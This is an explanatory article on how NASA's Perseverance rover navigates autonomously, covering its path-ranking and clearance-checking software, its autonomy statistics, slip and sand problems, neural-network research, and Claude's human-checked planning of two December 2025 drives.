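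The software does this for most of the image and turns the results into a height map, a grid with one height for each square of ground. (Engineers call such a map "2.5D" because a single height per square cannot represent an overhang.) The software keeps adding new measurements as the rover moves, which requires measuring how far the rover has gone. Wheel rotations are a poor guide because wheels slip, so AutoNav uses visual odometry, which tracks features of the ground from one pair of images to the next and calculates the rover's movement from them.

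### Ranking about 1,700 paths

According to IEEE Spectrum, ENav assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover. The rover can drive straight, drive in an arc or turn on the spot, and ENav combines these moves into longer paths. It then ranks the paths by factors such as travel time and the roughness of the ground. A simple cost of this kind would be

$$C = t + \lambda r$$

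where $t$ is the travel time, $r$ is the roughness, and $\lambda$ sets how long a detour is worth making to avoid rough ground. ENav's actual cost has more terms. Changes of steering add to the time, because the rover has to stop driving while its wheels turn to a new angle.

ENav ranks the paths before checking whether they are safe, because the safety check is slow. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports that checking one position takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on the rover's type of processor. The paper's simulations checked a position every 25 centimetres. At that spacing a 6-metre path has 24 positions, so 1,700 separate paths would need about 40,000 checks. Those would take roughly seven to ten minutes, while the rover at top speed drives a metre in 24 seconds.

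ENav instead starts with the best-ranked paths and usually checks only a handful. Figures in *MLNav* (2022), a paper on a research system that adds machine learning to this kind of planner, imply that the checks take about 4.5 seconds per planning cycle. If the best paths fail, ENav keeps looking, and the rover may have to stop and wait. If it finds no safe path, the drive ends and people on Earth decide what to do.

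### Checking that the wheels and belly clear a rock

Curiosity's older software treats the rover as a disk wide enough to contain it in any orientation, and keeps that disk clear of every obstacle. This is safe and quick to compute, but it prevents the rover from driving over rocks that would pass harmlessly between its wheels and from using many gaps it could fit through lengthwise.

Perseverance uses approximate clearance evaluation (ACE), which considers where each of the six wheels might stand. An exact answer would require simulating how the suspension settles on uneven ground, and that takes too long on the rover's computer. ACE calculates the worst case instead:

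1. For a given position and heading, it draws a box on the map around every place where each wheel could touch the ground.
2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. It works out the most extreme suspension angles, tilt and belly height that those wheel heights allow.
4. It rejects the position if any of these extremes breaks a safety limit.

The calculation in step 3 is fast because of the shape of the suspension. Otsu and colleagues describe each side as a pair of linked triangles. The angle of a link depends on the heights $z_a$ and $z_b$ of its two ends:

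$$\kappa = \varphi + \sin^{-1}\left(\frac{z_a - z_b}{l}\right)$$

where $l$ is the distance between the ends and $\varphi$ is a fixed angle. This angle always grows as the height difference grows, so the extreme heights give the extreme angles. ACE can ignore everything in between, and it takes the same time on any terrain.

Suppose a rock 35 centimetres high stands on flat ground ahead of the rover, whose belly is 60 centimetres above the ground. Suppose also that engineers require at least 15 centimetres of clearance and allow the possible height of any wheel to vary by no more than 30 centimetres. (The belly height and both limits are made up for this example.) Because camera measurements contain errors, ACE adds a margin to the heights in each wheel box. Otsu and colleagues found that a margin of 1.5 centimetres was enough in their tests.

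The first candidate path goes straight over the rock, which passes between the left and right wheels. Every wheel box contains only flat ground, so at worst all the wheels stand 1.5 centimetres low and the belly is at 58.5 centimetres. The smallest possible clearance is

$$c_{\min} = 58.5 - 35 = 23.5 \text{ cm}$$

less a little for any tilt. The path passes.

Another candidate runs slightly further to the left, which puts the rock inside the box of the front right wheel. The wheel might well miss the rock, but it could also climb it, so its height could be anywhere from −1.5 to 36.5 centimetres. That range is 38 centimetres, so ACE rejects the path. ACE would also accept a wide curve around the rock, but that path takes longer.

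Perseverance came across a rock of this height on 15 July 2023, in a boulder field named Snowdrift Peak, and steered around it. An animation in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) marks potential hazards on several of the paths ahead of the rover.

ACE's worst-case limits are reliable only if the height map is accurate. In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true state always stayed within the limits. When Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover for 130 metres in JPL's outdoor yard, 98.74 per cent of samples were within the limits. The largest errors were about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance. With the 1.5-centimetre margin, all the samples were within the limits, but 130 metres is too short to rule out rarer errors.

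The method still lets the rover cross much more terrain than the disk did. Otsu and colleagues simulated 20-metre trips across random rock fields. A version of the older method reached the goal 40 per cent of the time when rocks covered 10 per cent of the ground, and never reached it at 15 per cent coverage. The ACE-based planner succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time up to 15 per cent coverage, but did much worse at 20 per cent. Rocks typically cover less than 15 per cent of the ground in Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed.

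### Two computers and a moving rover

Perseverance's main computer has a RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor. IEEE Spectrum compares its power to that of a late-1990s iMac G3. McHenry and colleagues put its speed at 266 million instructions a second, about half of which go to housekeeping unrelated to navigation; Scharf gives a speed of 400 million. Faster radiation-hardened processors existed, but Curiosity already used the RAD750, and reusing proven hardware saved money and reduced risk.

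The main improvement is a second computer, the Vision Compute Element. It contains another RAD750 and a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. It helped guide the landing and now handles the two image tasks that need the most computation, visual odometry and measuring distances from stereo images. The main computer still builds the map, searches for paths and runs ACE. If the second computer failed, the main one could take over the image work, but the rover would drive much more slowly.

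With two computers, the rover can plan while its wheels are turning. It typically drives in arcs of about a metre. During each arc, the second computer processes the images taken as the arc began, while the main computer adds the previous measurements to the map and picks the next arc. McHenry and colleagues estimated that the rover would move at less than half the speed if it did these jobs one after another.

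Because of this overlap, ENav has to choose the next arc before the rover finishes the current one, so it plans from a predicted position. The newest measurements on its map come from images taken about two metres before the start of the arc it is planning. If a wheel slips, the rover will not be where ENav predicted. To allow for this, ENav enlarges the wheel boxes according to the slope of the ground, and enlarges them more towards the far end of the path. Just before the arc begins, it rechecks the chosen move using the latest estimate of the rover's position.

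### Why Curiosity drove so little of its way itself

Curiosity has to stop, take several pairs of images and process them before each short step. McHenry and colleagues report that it averages about 103 metres an hour when it drives to a waypoint without using its cameras to navigate. Visual odometry reduces this to 46, hazard avoidance alone to 15.7, and the two together to 11.3. Autonomous driving therefore used time and power that the scientists wanted for other work.

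Perseverance loses little speed by steering itself. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, up to December 2025, the rover averaged about 93 metres an hour when choosing its own path and 82 when following one from Earth. People may take over on harder ground, so these figures don't prove that the software is the faster driver.

Early in Curiosity's mission, small sharp rocks also began to punch holes in its wheels, and its version of AutoNav did not avoid such rocks. In JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021), project manager Jennifer Trosper says this is why Curiosity couldn't use AutoNav. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, mentions both the wheel damage and the mission's scientific priorities. By April 2022, nearly ten years after landing, Curiosity had driven only 1,116.7 metres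 with AutoNav. Perseverance has sturdier wheels, with 48 treads each instead of 24.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

Reports of Perseverance's autonomy usually give it as a percentage of the distance driven. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) covers the first Mars year, about 687 Earth days. Rankin and colleagues cover the Rapid Traverse Campaign of spring 2022, when the mission team put most science aside to reach an ancient river delta quickly.

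| Period | Total distance | Autonomous share | What the source counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Mars year after landing | 17.7 km | 88% | Distance that AutoNav evaluated | Verma and colleagues |
| 14 March to 14 April 2022 | 5,063 m | 94.8% | Distance driven with AutoNav | Rankin and colleagues |
| Landing to 28 October 2024 | Over 30 km | About 90% | Travel completed autonomously | IEEE Spectrum |
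| 19 June 2025 | 411.7 m | 98% | Distance on which the software chose its own way around hazards | Maimone and colleagues |
| Landing to 11 December 2025 | 42.3 km | 75.3% | Distance on which the software chose its own way around hazards | Maimone and colleagues |

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the furthest any rover has travelled in one sol, or Martian day. Its software chose the path for 403 of those metres. The previous record, 347.7 metres, was also Perseverance's. About 6.2 per cent of Curiosity's driving has been autonomous, according to IEEE Spectrum.

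Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90 per cent of Perseverance's driving has been autonomous, which seems to contradict the 75.3 per cent in their own table. The two figures probably count different things. For another 23.4 per cent of the distance, the rover followed a path sent from Earth and ignored the results of any image processing on board, but its software may still have mapped and assessed the ground during some of those drives. If the 90 per cent includes those drives, it measures how often the software examined the ground. Verma and colleagues' use of the word "evaluate" for their 88 per cent fits this explanation.

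Perseverance has chosen its own way around hazards for about three quarters of its journey, a large change from earlier rovers. Before Perseverance, the longest distance a rover had evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach.

### What the percentage leaves out

Even a share of 100 per cent would not mean that the rover had decided where to go. Before the Rapid Traverse Campaign, planners on Earth laid out the route weeks in advance. They placed waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart and marked keep-out zones around places such as possible sand traps. ENav found a way from one waypoint to the next. Of the four questions asked at the start, the percentage mainly helps answer who steers around hazards. It is little help in determining who chooses the goal, plans the route or recovers the vehicle.

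Planners can also raise the percentage by choosing easier ground. The straight line to the delta was only 2.4 kilometres, but it crossed Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops where AutoNav would have had trouble. The planners chose a 4.8-kilometre route around it, partly because AutoNav had already worked well on similar terrain to that along the route. The choice was sensible, and the rover arrived in 24 drives, against a forecast of 22. But the 94.8 per cent measures AutoNav's use on a route that people had chosen to suit it.

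Another drawback of measuring autonomy by distance is that detours count in full. The planned route through Snowdrift Peak was 520 metres long, but Perseverance drove 759 metres. Much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering around rocks that orbital images hadn't shown. These detours made the crossing possible, and JPL estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more sols for it, but they also increased the total distance driven autonomously. A short, difficult climb that people direct by hand may take days of work and add very little distance.

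The autonomous share for the Rapid Traverse Campaign also does not fall when the rover stops driving and needs people to help it recover. On sol 385 of the mission, Perseverance had to pass between two craters whose rims planners had marked as keep-out zones. It had driven about 470 metres since people last confirmed its position, and its position estimate had become too uncertain to ensure that it would stay out of both zones. ENav found no acceptable path, so the rover stopped until planners could work out its position from new images. Five sols later, a software fault restarted the computer mid-drive. The rover did not drive for the next four sols while people diagnosed the fault and restored the information it had lost.

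### Finding its own position

The stop on sol 385 reflects a general limitation of visual odometry. It measures movement from one step to the next, and small errors add up. On long drives the estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location*. The height map around the rover is still accurate, so ENav can avoid nearby rocks. But planners mark keep-out zones on maps made from orbit, and the rover can't calculate its distance from a zone without an accurate position on that map. People used to correct the position by comparing a panorama from the rover with orbital images, which could take a day or more.

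Perseverance can now work out its own position on Mars. Using a method JPL calls Mars Global Localization, it takes five pairs of stereo images, converts them into a view from above, and searches an onboard orbital map for the matching place. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the process takes about two minutes and finds the position to within about 25 centimetres. The rover first used it successfully in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, and did so again on 16 February.

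The calculation runs on a commercial Snapdragon processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Maimone and colleagues say it is more than 20 times as fast as the RAD750, but its memory is not hardened against radiation. They found at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold a value. Engineers wrote software to avoid the faulty cells. The rover also now runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed because of a memory error, and the next two gave identical results.

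Knowing its position should let the rover drive a kilometre or more on a single plan. It would also have helped on sol 385, when the gap between the craters was probably wide enough but uncertainty about the rover's position was the problem. People still supply the orbital map, the route and the keep-out zones.

### Sand, slip and bland ground

A height map records the shape of the ground but not how firm it is. Packed soil and loose sand can have exactly the same shape, and ENav would give them the same clearance. The difference shows up as slip, the share of the wheels' motion that fails to move the rover:

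$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{distance moved}}{\text{distance the wheels rolled}}$$

ENav's allowance for slip depends on the slope, so it can be badly wrong where the ground is looser than its steepness suggests.

This happened in the autumn of 2024, when Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero crater up a 15-to-20-degree slope named Summerland Trail. Planners had expected an easy drive, because the ground looked like soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and many drives ended early even after engineers raised the limit on slip. The planners had misjudged the sand too, but they could change their minds when they noticed rocks showing through the surface on the north side of the hill and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They got the rover there partly by driving it backwards and sideways along the slope, and it eventually reached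 the top.

At a place called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 per cent on slopes of around 20 degrees. At that rate, the wheels roll a metre to move the rover less than 6 centimetres. The scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to study and sent the rover elsewhere.

AutoNav can at least measure slip once it happens, because visual odometry compares the rover's actual movement with the turning of its wheels. This method needs visible features to track, and late in 2024 the rover crossed a 75-metre stretch with so few that visual odometry failed 34 times. Maimone and colleagues count this as 42 per cent of all visual odometry failures in the mission. Two drives stopped early. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They accepted the risk because the ground had proved firm and the rover's design should let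 it free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

Rankin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoNav assesses terrain only by its geometry, so planners have to mark sand traps themselves, which they can do only where they recognise the sand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes adding a learned estimate of how easily the rover can cross a patch of ground, while keeping the geometric checks.

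## Where neural networks are used in Mars rover work

The software that drives a rover on Mars uses rules and search rather than neural networks. The learned terrain estimate from *Learning to Drive on Mars* has not yet run there, and neither have many of the neural networks that researchers have built for rovers. Other networks, running on computers on Earth, have helped the missions assess landing sites, sort pictures and, for two days in December 2025, plan drives.

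News reports often mix up these cases, so the table sorts the main systems by where they have run.

| System | Job | Neural network? | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENav | Picks Perseverance's path between waypoints | No | On the rover |
| AEGIS | Picks rocks for instruments to measure | No | On Curiosity and Perseverance |
| SPOC | Labels types of ground in images | Yes | On Earth, for mission work |
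| MSLNet | Sorts Curiosity's pictures by content | Yes | On Earth, for an image archive |
| Claude | Placed waypoints for two drives | Yes | On Earth, for mission work |
| MLNav | Predicts which paths will pass ENav's safety check | Yes | In research simulations |
| Learned traversability | Predicts how badly the wheels will slip | Yes | On a research rover on Earth |

### Onboard software that people call AI

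On 5 October 2023 Perseverance began using scheduling software called On Board Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the software as artificial intelligence. Until then, people on Earth fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. On Board Planner adjusts the schedule as the rover works, using current conditions and the time each activity actually takes, which has cut the rover's idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10 per cent. Software can build and revise a schedule with search and priority rules alone, so the AI label doesn't establish that the planner uses a neural network.

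AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses rocks for Curiosity's and Perseverance's instruments to measure. Scientists set the parameters beforehand, such as a preference for large, pale rocks, and the software can then find one in a new image and measure it without waiting for Earth. Scharf describes AEGIS as rigid, rules-based processing combined with statistical measures, and contrasts it with modern machine learning, so it is not learned in the way a deep network is. It also has no part in steering, and only chooses which rock to measure after people and the driving software have brought the rover to the place.

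### Labelling the ground: SPOC and AI4Mars

Planners need to know what the ground is made of as well as its shape, and JPL built a neural network to help with this. SPOC, short for Soil Property and Object Classification, is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. A grid that responds to sand ripples will therefore respond to them anywhere in the picture. For each pixel, a network of this kind computes a score $z_k$ for every class of terrain $k$ and usually turns the scores into probabilities:

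$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label.

*Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) describes two versions of a neural network. One sorted each pixel of images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, into 17 classes of terrain to help choose a landing site for Perseverance. It achieved high accuracy even though experts had labelled only scattered parts of the images. Engineers trained the other version on pictures from Curiosity's navigation cameras and used it to label images from the rover's first 938 sols. Both versions ran on computers on Earth. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), the Curiosity version was meant to identify areas where the wheels slip, while the orbital version estimated how easily a rover could cross the candidate landing sites.

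*MANTLE* (Durai and Doran, 2026) reports that a related network by Masahiro Ono of JPL and others labelled 94.9 per cent of pixels correctly, although a shortage of labelled images limited how well it generalised. Per-pixel accuracy also gives most weight to the most common terrain, so a network could score well on a plain of firm soil while missing a patch of sand that would trap a rover.

The shortage of labels led JPL to create AI4Mars, a public collection of labelled rover images. It contains about 326,000 labels on 35,000 images from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. Members of the public outlined areas of ground, with ten people labelling each image. Rover planners and scientists made about 1,500 more labels to check the results. *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration* (2024) lists the four categories as soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks. Training on AI4Mars made SPOC more accurate,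 according to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration*.

The labels have two weaknesses. Durai and Doran found the hand-drawn outlines imprecise, especially around small boulders. More importantly, the labels record how the ground looked to a person, who may misjudge its firmness. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* attributes slip-prediction errors mainly to the failure of vision-based methods to characterise sandy soil fully. It suggests adding thermal inertia, a measure of how slowly the ground warms and cools, because it and slip depend on some of the same physical properties of sand.

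### Sorting images for scientists

NASA's Planetary Data System has an online Imaging Atlas of about 22 million pictures, too many for anyone to browse. Durai and Doran cite work that applied AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to searching the atlas by content. MSLNet, a network from the same line of work, sorts the Curiosity rover's pictures by what they show. It is named after Curiosity's mission, the Mars Science Laboratory. Its developers started with a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on labelled images from Mars, which requires far fewer labels than starting from random weights.

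A related network, HiRISENet, does the same for pictures from orbit. An expanded version of its training set has 73,031 examples, made by cutting sections from 180 HiRISE images and adding altered copies. Nearly 40,000 of them are in the class "other", so a program that always answered "other" would be right about 55 per cent of the time, and that is the baseline for judging such a network's accuracy. A different convolutional network, used to find fresh impact craters in orbital images, reached 97.5 per cent accuracy.

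These networks can be useful without being especially reliable. If one mislabels a picture, a scientist misses an image or has to skip an irrelevant one, but the rover is in no danger.

### How Claude planned two drives

In December 2025, engineers at JPL's Rover Operations Center used Claude to plan two of Perseverance's drives, a job that human planners normally do by hand. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic that can process images as well as text.

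NASA JPL reports that Claude analysed HiRISE images and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints along it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail about the procedure:

1. Engineers collected data and know-how from their years of driving the rover and supplied them through Claude Code, a tool in which the model can write software.
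2. Claude examined the overhead images and built up the path from ten-metre segments.
3. It criticised its own waypoints and revised them.
4. It wrote the plan as commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers developed for the mission of Spirit and Opportunity. The language is based on XML, which stores each piece of data between named tags.

NASA JPL says in its release that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic writes that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. Anthropic's account seems more likely, because the one correction it describes in detail came from those pictures.

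Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are readings a spacecraft sends home about its own state. This simulation, a routine check that the team runs every day, confirmed that the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted where the rover would be along the route. Checking so many variables is little evidence that the terrain data were right, since a simulation can include only the sand that people or instruments have already detected.

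Anthropic reports that the engineers had to make only minor changes to Claude's route. Ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. According to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, the drivers also planned the start of the second drive themselves, using pictures of the ground ahead.

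Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude had no contact with it during either drive.

### Who drove the rover

Two articles overstate Claude's role in the Perseverance demonstration. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) reported that the model had "planned and executed entirely" the rover's route. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, on Space.com, called the demonstration an "AI-driven test drive".

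NASA's map of the second drive shows both Claude's planned path and the rover's actual path. It also marks "keep-in zones", the only areas in which Perseverance's self-driving software may choose a route. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that the rover considered from moment to moment. Claude decided roughly where the rover should go, people corrected and completed the plan, and the onboard software chose the path between waypoints, much as it does on a route planned by people.

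Astronomy's article later mentions the engineers' manual changes and the AutoNav system. NASA JPL's release probably contributed to the exaggeration, since its introduction says the AI created a route without input from human route planners. That claim is hard to reconcile with NASA's caption about the opening stretch.

### Whether planning became faster

Anthropic writes that the engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time and make the drives more consistent. This forecast does not appear in NASA JPL's release, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic gives no planning times with and without Claude, and two drives would be too few to establish an average.

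The time saved depends on how much work remains for people. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner needs two hours to draft a route and one to check it. If Claude does the drafting and the check still takes an hour, the planner's time falls from three hours to one. If the planner needs two hours to check an unfamiliar route, it falls only to two. Preparing the data for Claude also takes time, though engineers could reuse much of it.

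As of late October 2026, neither NASA nor Anthropic appears to have announced another drive planned this way. On 12 October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". The team might use Claude for drafts without announcing it, but the public evidence covers only a two-day demonstration.

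### MLNav: predicting the result of a safety check

ENav ranks its candidate paths before running ACE, its slow clearance check, so the ranking doesn't account for which paths will pass. Among scattered rocks, many of the top-ranked paths fail and the search takes longer.

*MLNav* adds a learned prediction to the ranking:

$$C_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\,C_{\text{predicted}}$$

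Here $C_{\text{goal}}$ is ENav's usual cost, $C_{\text{predicted}}$ is the predicted risk that the path fails the check, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. A convolutional network called a U-Net takes the height map as input and estimates the risk at every square for eight possible rover headings. One run covers the whole map, so looking up a path's risk afterwards takes almost no time.

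The researchers labelled the training data automatically by running ACE on simulated terrain and treating its results as correct. They collected 12,000 height maps, trained the network on 9,500 and kept the rest for validation, where its predictions were right 95.1 per cent of the time. In use, ACE still checks the paths that the network ranks highest, and the rover may drive only on one that passes. A bad prediction can therefore waste time or lead to a longer route, but it cannot make ACE accept a path that it would otherwise reject.

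The researchers compared the planners on 1,500 simulated terrains. The table shows the results on the harder ones, which were steeper or had more rocks. ENav normally runs at least 275 checks per planning cycle, even if it finds a safe path sooner. The last two columns show the results without that minimum.

| Result on hard terrain | ENav | MLNav | ENav, no minimum | MLNav, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
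| Trips that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Extra distance over a straight line | 25.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| ACE checks per planning cycle | 377 | 283 | 216 | 90 |
| Cycles needing an extended search | 20% | 7.1% | 19% | 6.5% |

The network clearly made the search more efficient, but it barely improved the share of successful trips, and the researchers put that difference within the margin of error. No trial failed by breaking a safety limit. In a further test, the researchers let MLNav combine arcs of different lengths, and 78.8 per cent of trips succeeded. They report no ENav run with the same arcs, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the network.

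*MLNav*'s main claim is a tenfold reduction in checks on real Martian terrain. In simulations of the ground from two of Perseverance's drives, ENav averaged 284 and 271 checks, and MLNav about 43 and 28. But MLNav ran without the minimum of 275 checks, while ENav probably kept it, since its averages are so close to 275. On easy simulated terrain, removing the minimum cut ENav's own checks from 275 to 74, and the network then reduced them to 39. The network itself may therefore account for a reduction closer to half.

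The same problem affects the reported time saving. *MLNav* gives 4.5 seconds per cycle for ENav and 1.1 for MLNav, at 12 milliseconds per check on the rover's type of processor. ENav without the minimum would need about 2.6 seconds, so the network accounts for only 1.5 seconds of the 3.4-second difference. These figures exclude the network's own running time, which was 0.125 seconds on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics processor, which Perseverance doesn't have.

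### Learning from where the wheels slipped

MLNav predicts the result of a geometric check, so it cannot recognise loose sand any better than ACE can. *Learning to Drive on Mars*, from September 2026, tries to address this limitation by learning from the rover's own experience.

The dataset covers 500 sols and 45 kilometres, nearly all of Perseverance's driving up to then. It includes 43,000 images, with a stereo pair for about every metre of driving. It also records the rover's position, acceleration, tilt and suspension angles about eight times a second, with estimates of wheel slip. The researchers projected the wheel tracks back into pictures taken before the rover crossed the ground. This paired the appearance of a patch of ground with the slip the rover later experienced there, so no one had to guess which patches were sand.

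Large slips are rare in the data, because people and ENav do their best to avoid them. A network trained simply to predict slip could do well on average by nearly always predicting a low value. The researchers trained theirs to rank patches instead. For a patch $i$ and another patch $j$ in the wheel tracks, the main training error is

$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S_{ij}} e^{\ell_{ik}} + \sum_m e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

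where $\ell$ measures how similar the network's descriptions of two patches are. $S_{ij}$ contains the patches whose slip differs from that of $i$ by at least as much as $j$'s does, and $m$ runs over ground that the rover avoided, such as boulders and ripples. If $i$ slipped by 5 per cent, $j$ by 8 and $k$ by 40, training makes the description of $i$ more like that of $j$ than that of $k$.

A second training step matches each patch with the tilt, suspension angles and acceleration recorded on it. Without this step, the correlation between predicted and actual slip rankings fell from 0.72 to 0.32.

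The last part of the network predicts a range of slip for each pixel, from a low estimate $q_{10}$ through the median $q_{50}$ to a high one $q_{90}$. The hazard score is

$$h = \max(q_{90} - q_{10},\; q_{50})$$

so ground scores badly if the network expects slip or if it is very unsure. Take some invented values. Firm soil with estimates of 2, 5 and 12 per cent scores 0.10. A sand ripple with 20, 45 and 60 scores 0.45. A strange surface with 2, 10 and 70 scores 0.68, the worst of the three, although its median is low.

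On 35 sols held out of training, the method had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.816 for the best competing method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe pixel receives a worse score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the threshold the researchers used, 83.5 per cent of the pixels the network flagged were unsafe, but it missed 30.5 per cent of all unsafe pixels. It could still be a valuable addition to software that estimates firmness only from slope, but it would be a poor replacement for planners' keep-out zones.

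The researchers also connected the network to a modified version of Perseverance's flight software and drove a test rover on Earth with the same kind of wheels and suspension. The hazard score penalized risky paths and could close off squares of the map, and ACE still ran afterwards. Although the network had trained only on Martian drives, it gave usable scores for pictures of the test site, and the rover drove around several boulders. But the tests took place mainly on flat ground with large rocks, which ENav can already avoid by geometry. They did not show that the rover would avoid sand, the main reason for adding the network. The rover's computer was too weak to run the network, so it ran on a separate graphics server connected to the rover.

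Other researchers are trying vision-language models for the same purpose. In *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026), a model scores every pixel of a camera image against a written description of ground that is safe to cross. A planner converts the scores into speeds and finds the quickest path. The team tested this on a physical rover on Earth and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers, with no training specific to the task. *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge how complicated the terrain is and switch between cautious and faster navigation modes. The paper reports 79.5 per cent better efficiency than with a single cautious mode. No Mars mission has adopted either system.

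### The argument against a neural network at the wheel

Rover engineers have reasons for keeping neural networks away from the steering, several of which appear in *MLNav* itself. Put together, they make the following argument:

1. The rover has too little computing power to run a useful network.
2. Nobody can verify a network well enough to guarantee that it will drive safely.
3. Nobody can repair or rescue the rover, so one bad mistake could end the mission.
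4. A network would drive only slightly better than the software the rover already has.
5. A neural network should therefore not steer a rover.

Perseverance is short of computing power. MLNav's U-Net takes up 130 megabytes, about half of the main processor's working memory, not counting any stored maps. The network in *Learning to Drive on Mars* is even larger.

But this limit applies to one computer. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which arrived with Perseverance, flew with a Snapdragon 801, a processor made for smartphones. Perseverance now uses its own Snapdragon to find its position. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes satellites that have gone further by running neural networks. A French satellite launched in 2004 used a small one to process signals. In 2020, the European satellite Phi-Sat-1 ran a convolutional network that detected clouds, so that it could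 send only the useful pictures to Earth. Lupu and colleagues trained an image network on board a small satellite and used its output to point the craft at the Moon. Their satellite carried a Jetson TX2 NX, which is closely related to the computer that ran MLNav's network in an eighth of a second.

These flights weaken the premise more for future rovers than for Perseverance. The satellites flew in low Earth orbit, where the Earth's magnetic field gives some protection from radiation. Perseverance repeats its position calculation to guard against memory errors in its Snapdragon, which works because the rover can do so while parked. But a network that steers would have to give a reliable answer every metre or so.

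Verification is a harder problem. *MLNav* describes learned methods as inherently unpredictable and notes that there is no mathematical guarantee they will behave correctly. It therefore lets the network suggest paths but leaves the decision to ACE. This addresses the problem well for rocks and slopes, because engineers can analyse ACE's rules without understanding the network, but it doesn't help with sand, which ACE cannot detect.

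The arrangement in *Learning to Drive on Mars* partly limits the harm from a network's mistakes about sand. The network can penalize or forbid a path, but it cannot override ACE. If it mistakes firm soil for sand, the rover takes a detour, and if it misses a sand trap, the rover is often no worse off than it would be with ENav alone. The exception is when a false alarm diverts the rover from good ground onto sand that the network has missed. Planners who trusted the network might also draw fewer keep-out zones, which would make its misses more serious.

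Every error is more serious on Mars because nobody can repair the rover. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A taxi company can learn from minor crashes, but a rover team may have only one vehicle and few examples of serious failure to train on. Errors are just as serious when geometric software or human planners make them, and both also misjudge sand. The relevant comparison is therefore between their error rate and that of the combined system, which nobody has measured on Mars.

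Engineers can correct a network after launch. Durai and Doran propose keeping a large, general image network on the rover permanently and sending up additional parts, each trained on Earth for one job. These parts would range from kilobytes to megabytes, small enough for the slow link to Mars. One of their two examples sorts orbital images into seven kinds of landform with 92.6 per cent accuracy. The other outlines boulders in Curiosity's pictures. On later sols that the network hadn't trained on, the predicted and true outlines overlapped by 73.5 per cent of their combined area. This is still a research proposal, and an update would arrive too late to help a rover that is already stuck.

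How much MLNav improves on ENav depends on the terrain. Perseverance already chooses its own path for most of its distance and loses little speed by doing so. On easy terrain in simulation, ENav reached its goal every time, and MLNav shortened the trips by less than half a per cent. On Board Planner made the mission more productive by rescheduling the rover's daily activities. If a rover spends most of its time on easy terrain, better scheduling may well help the mission more than better navigation.

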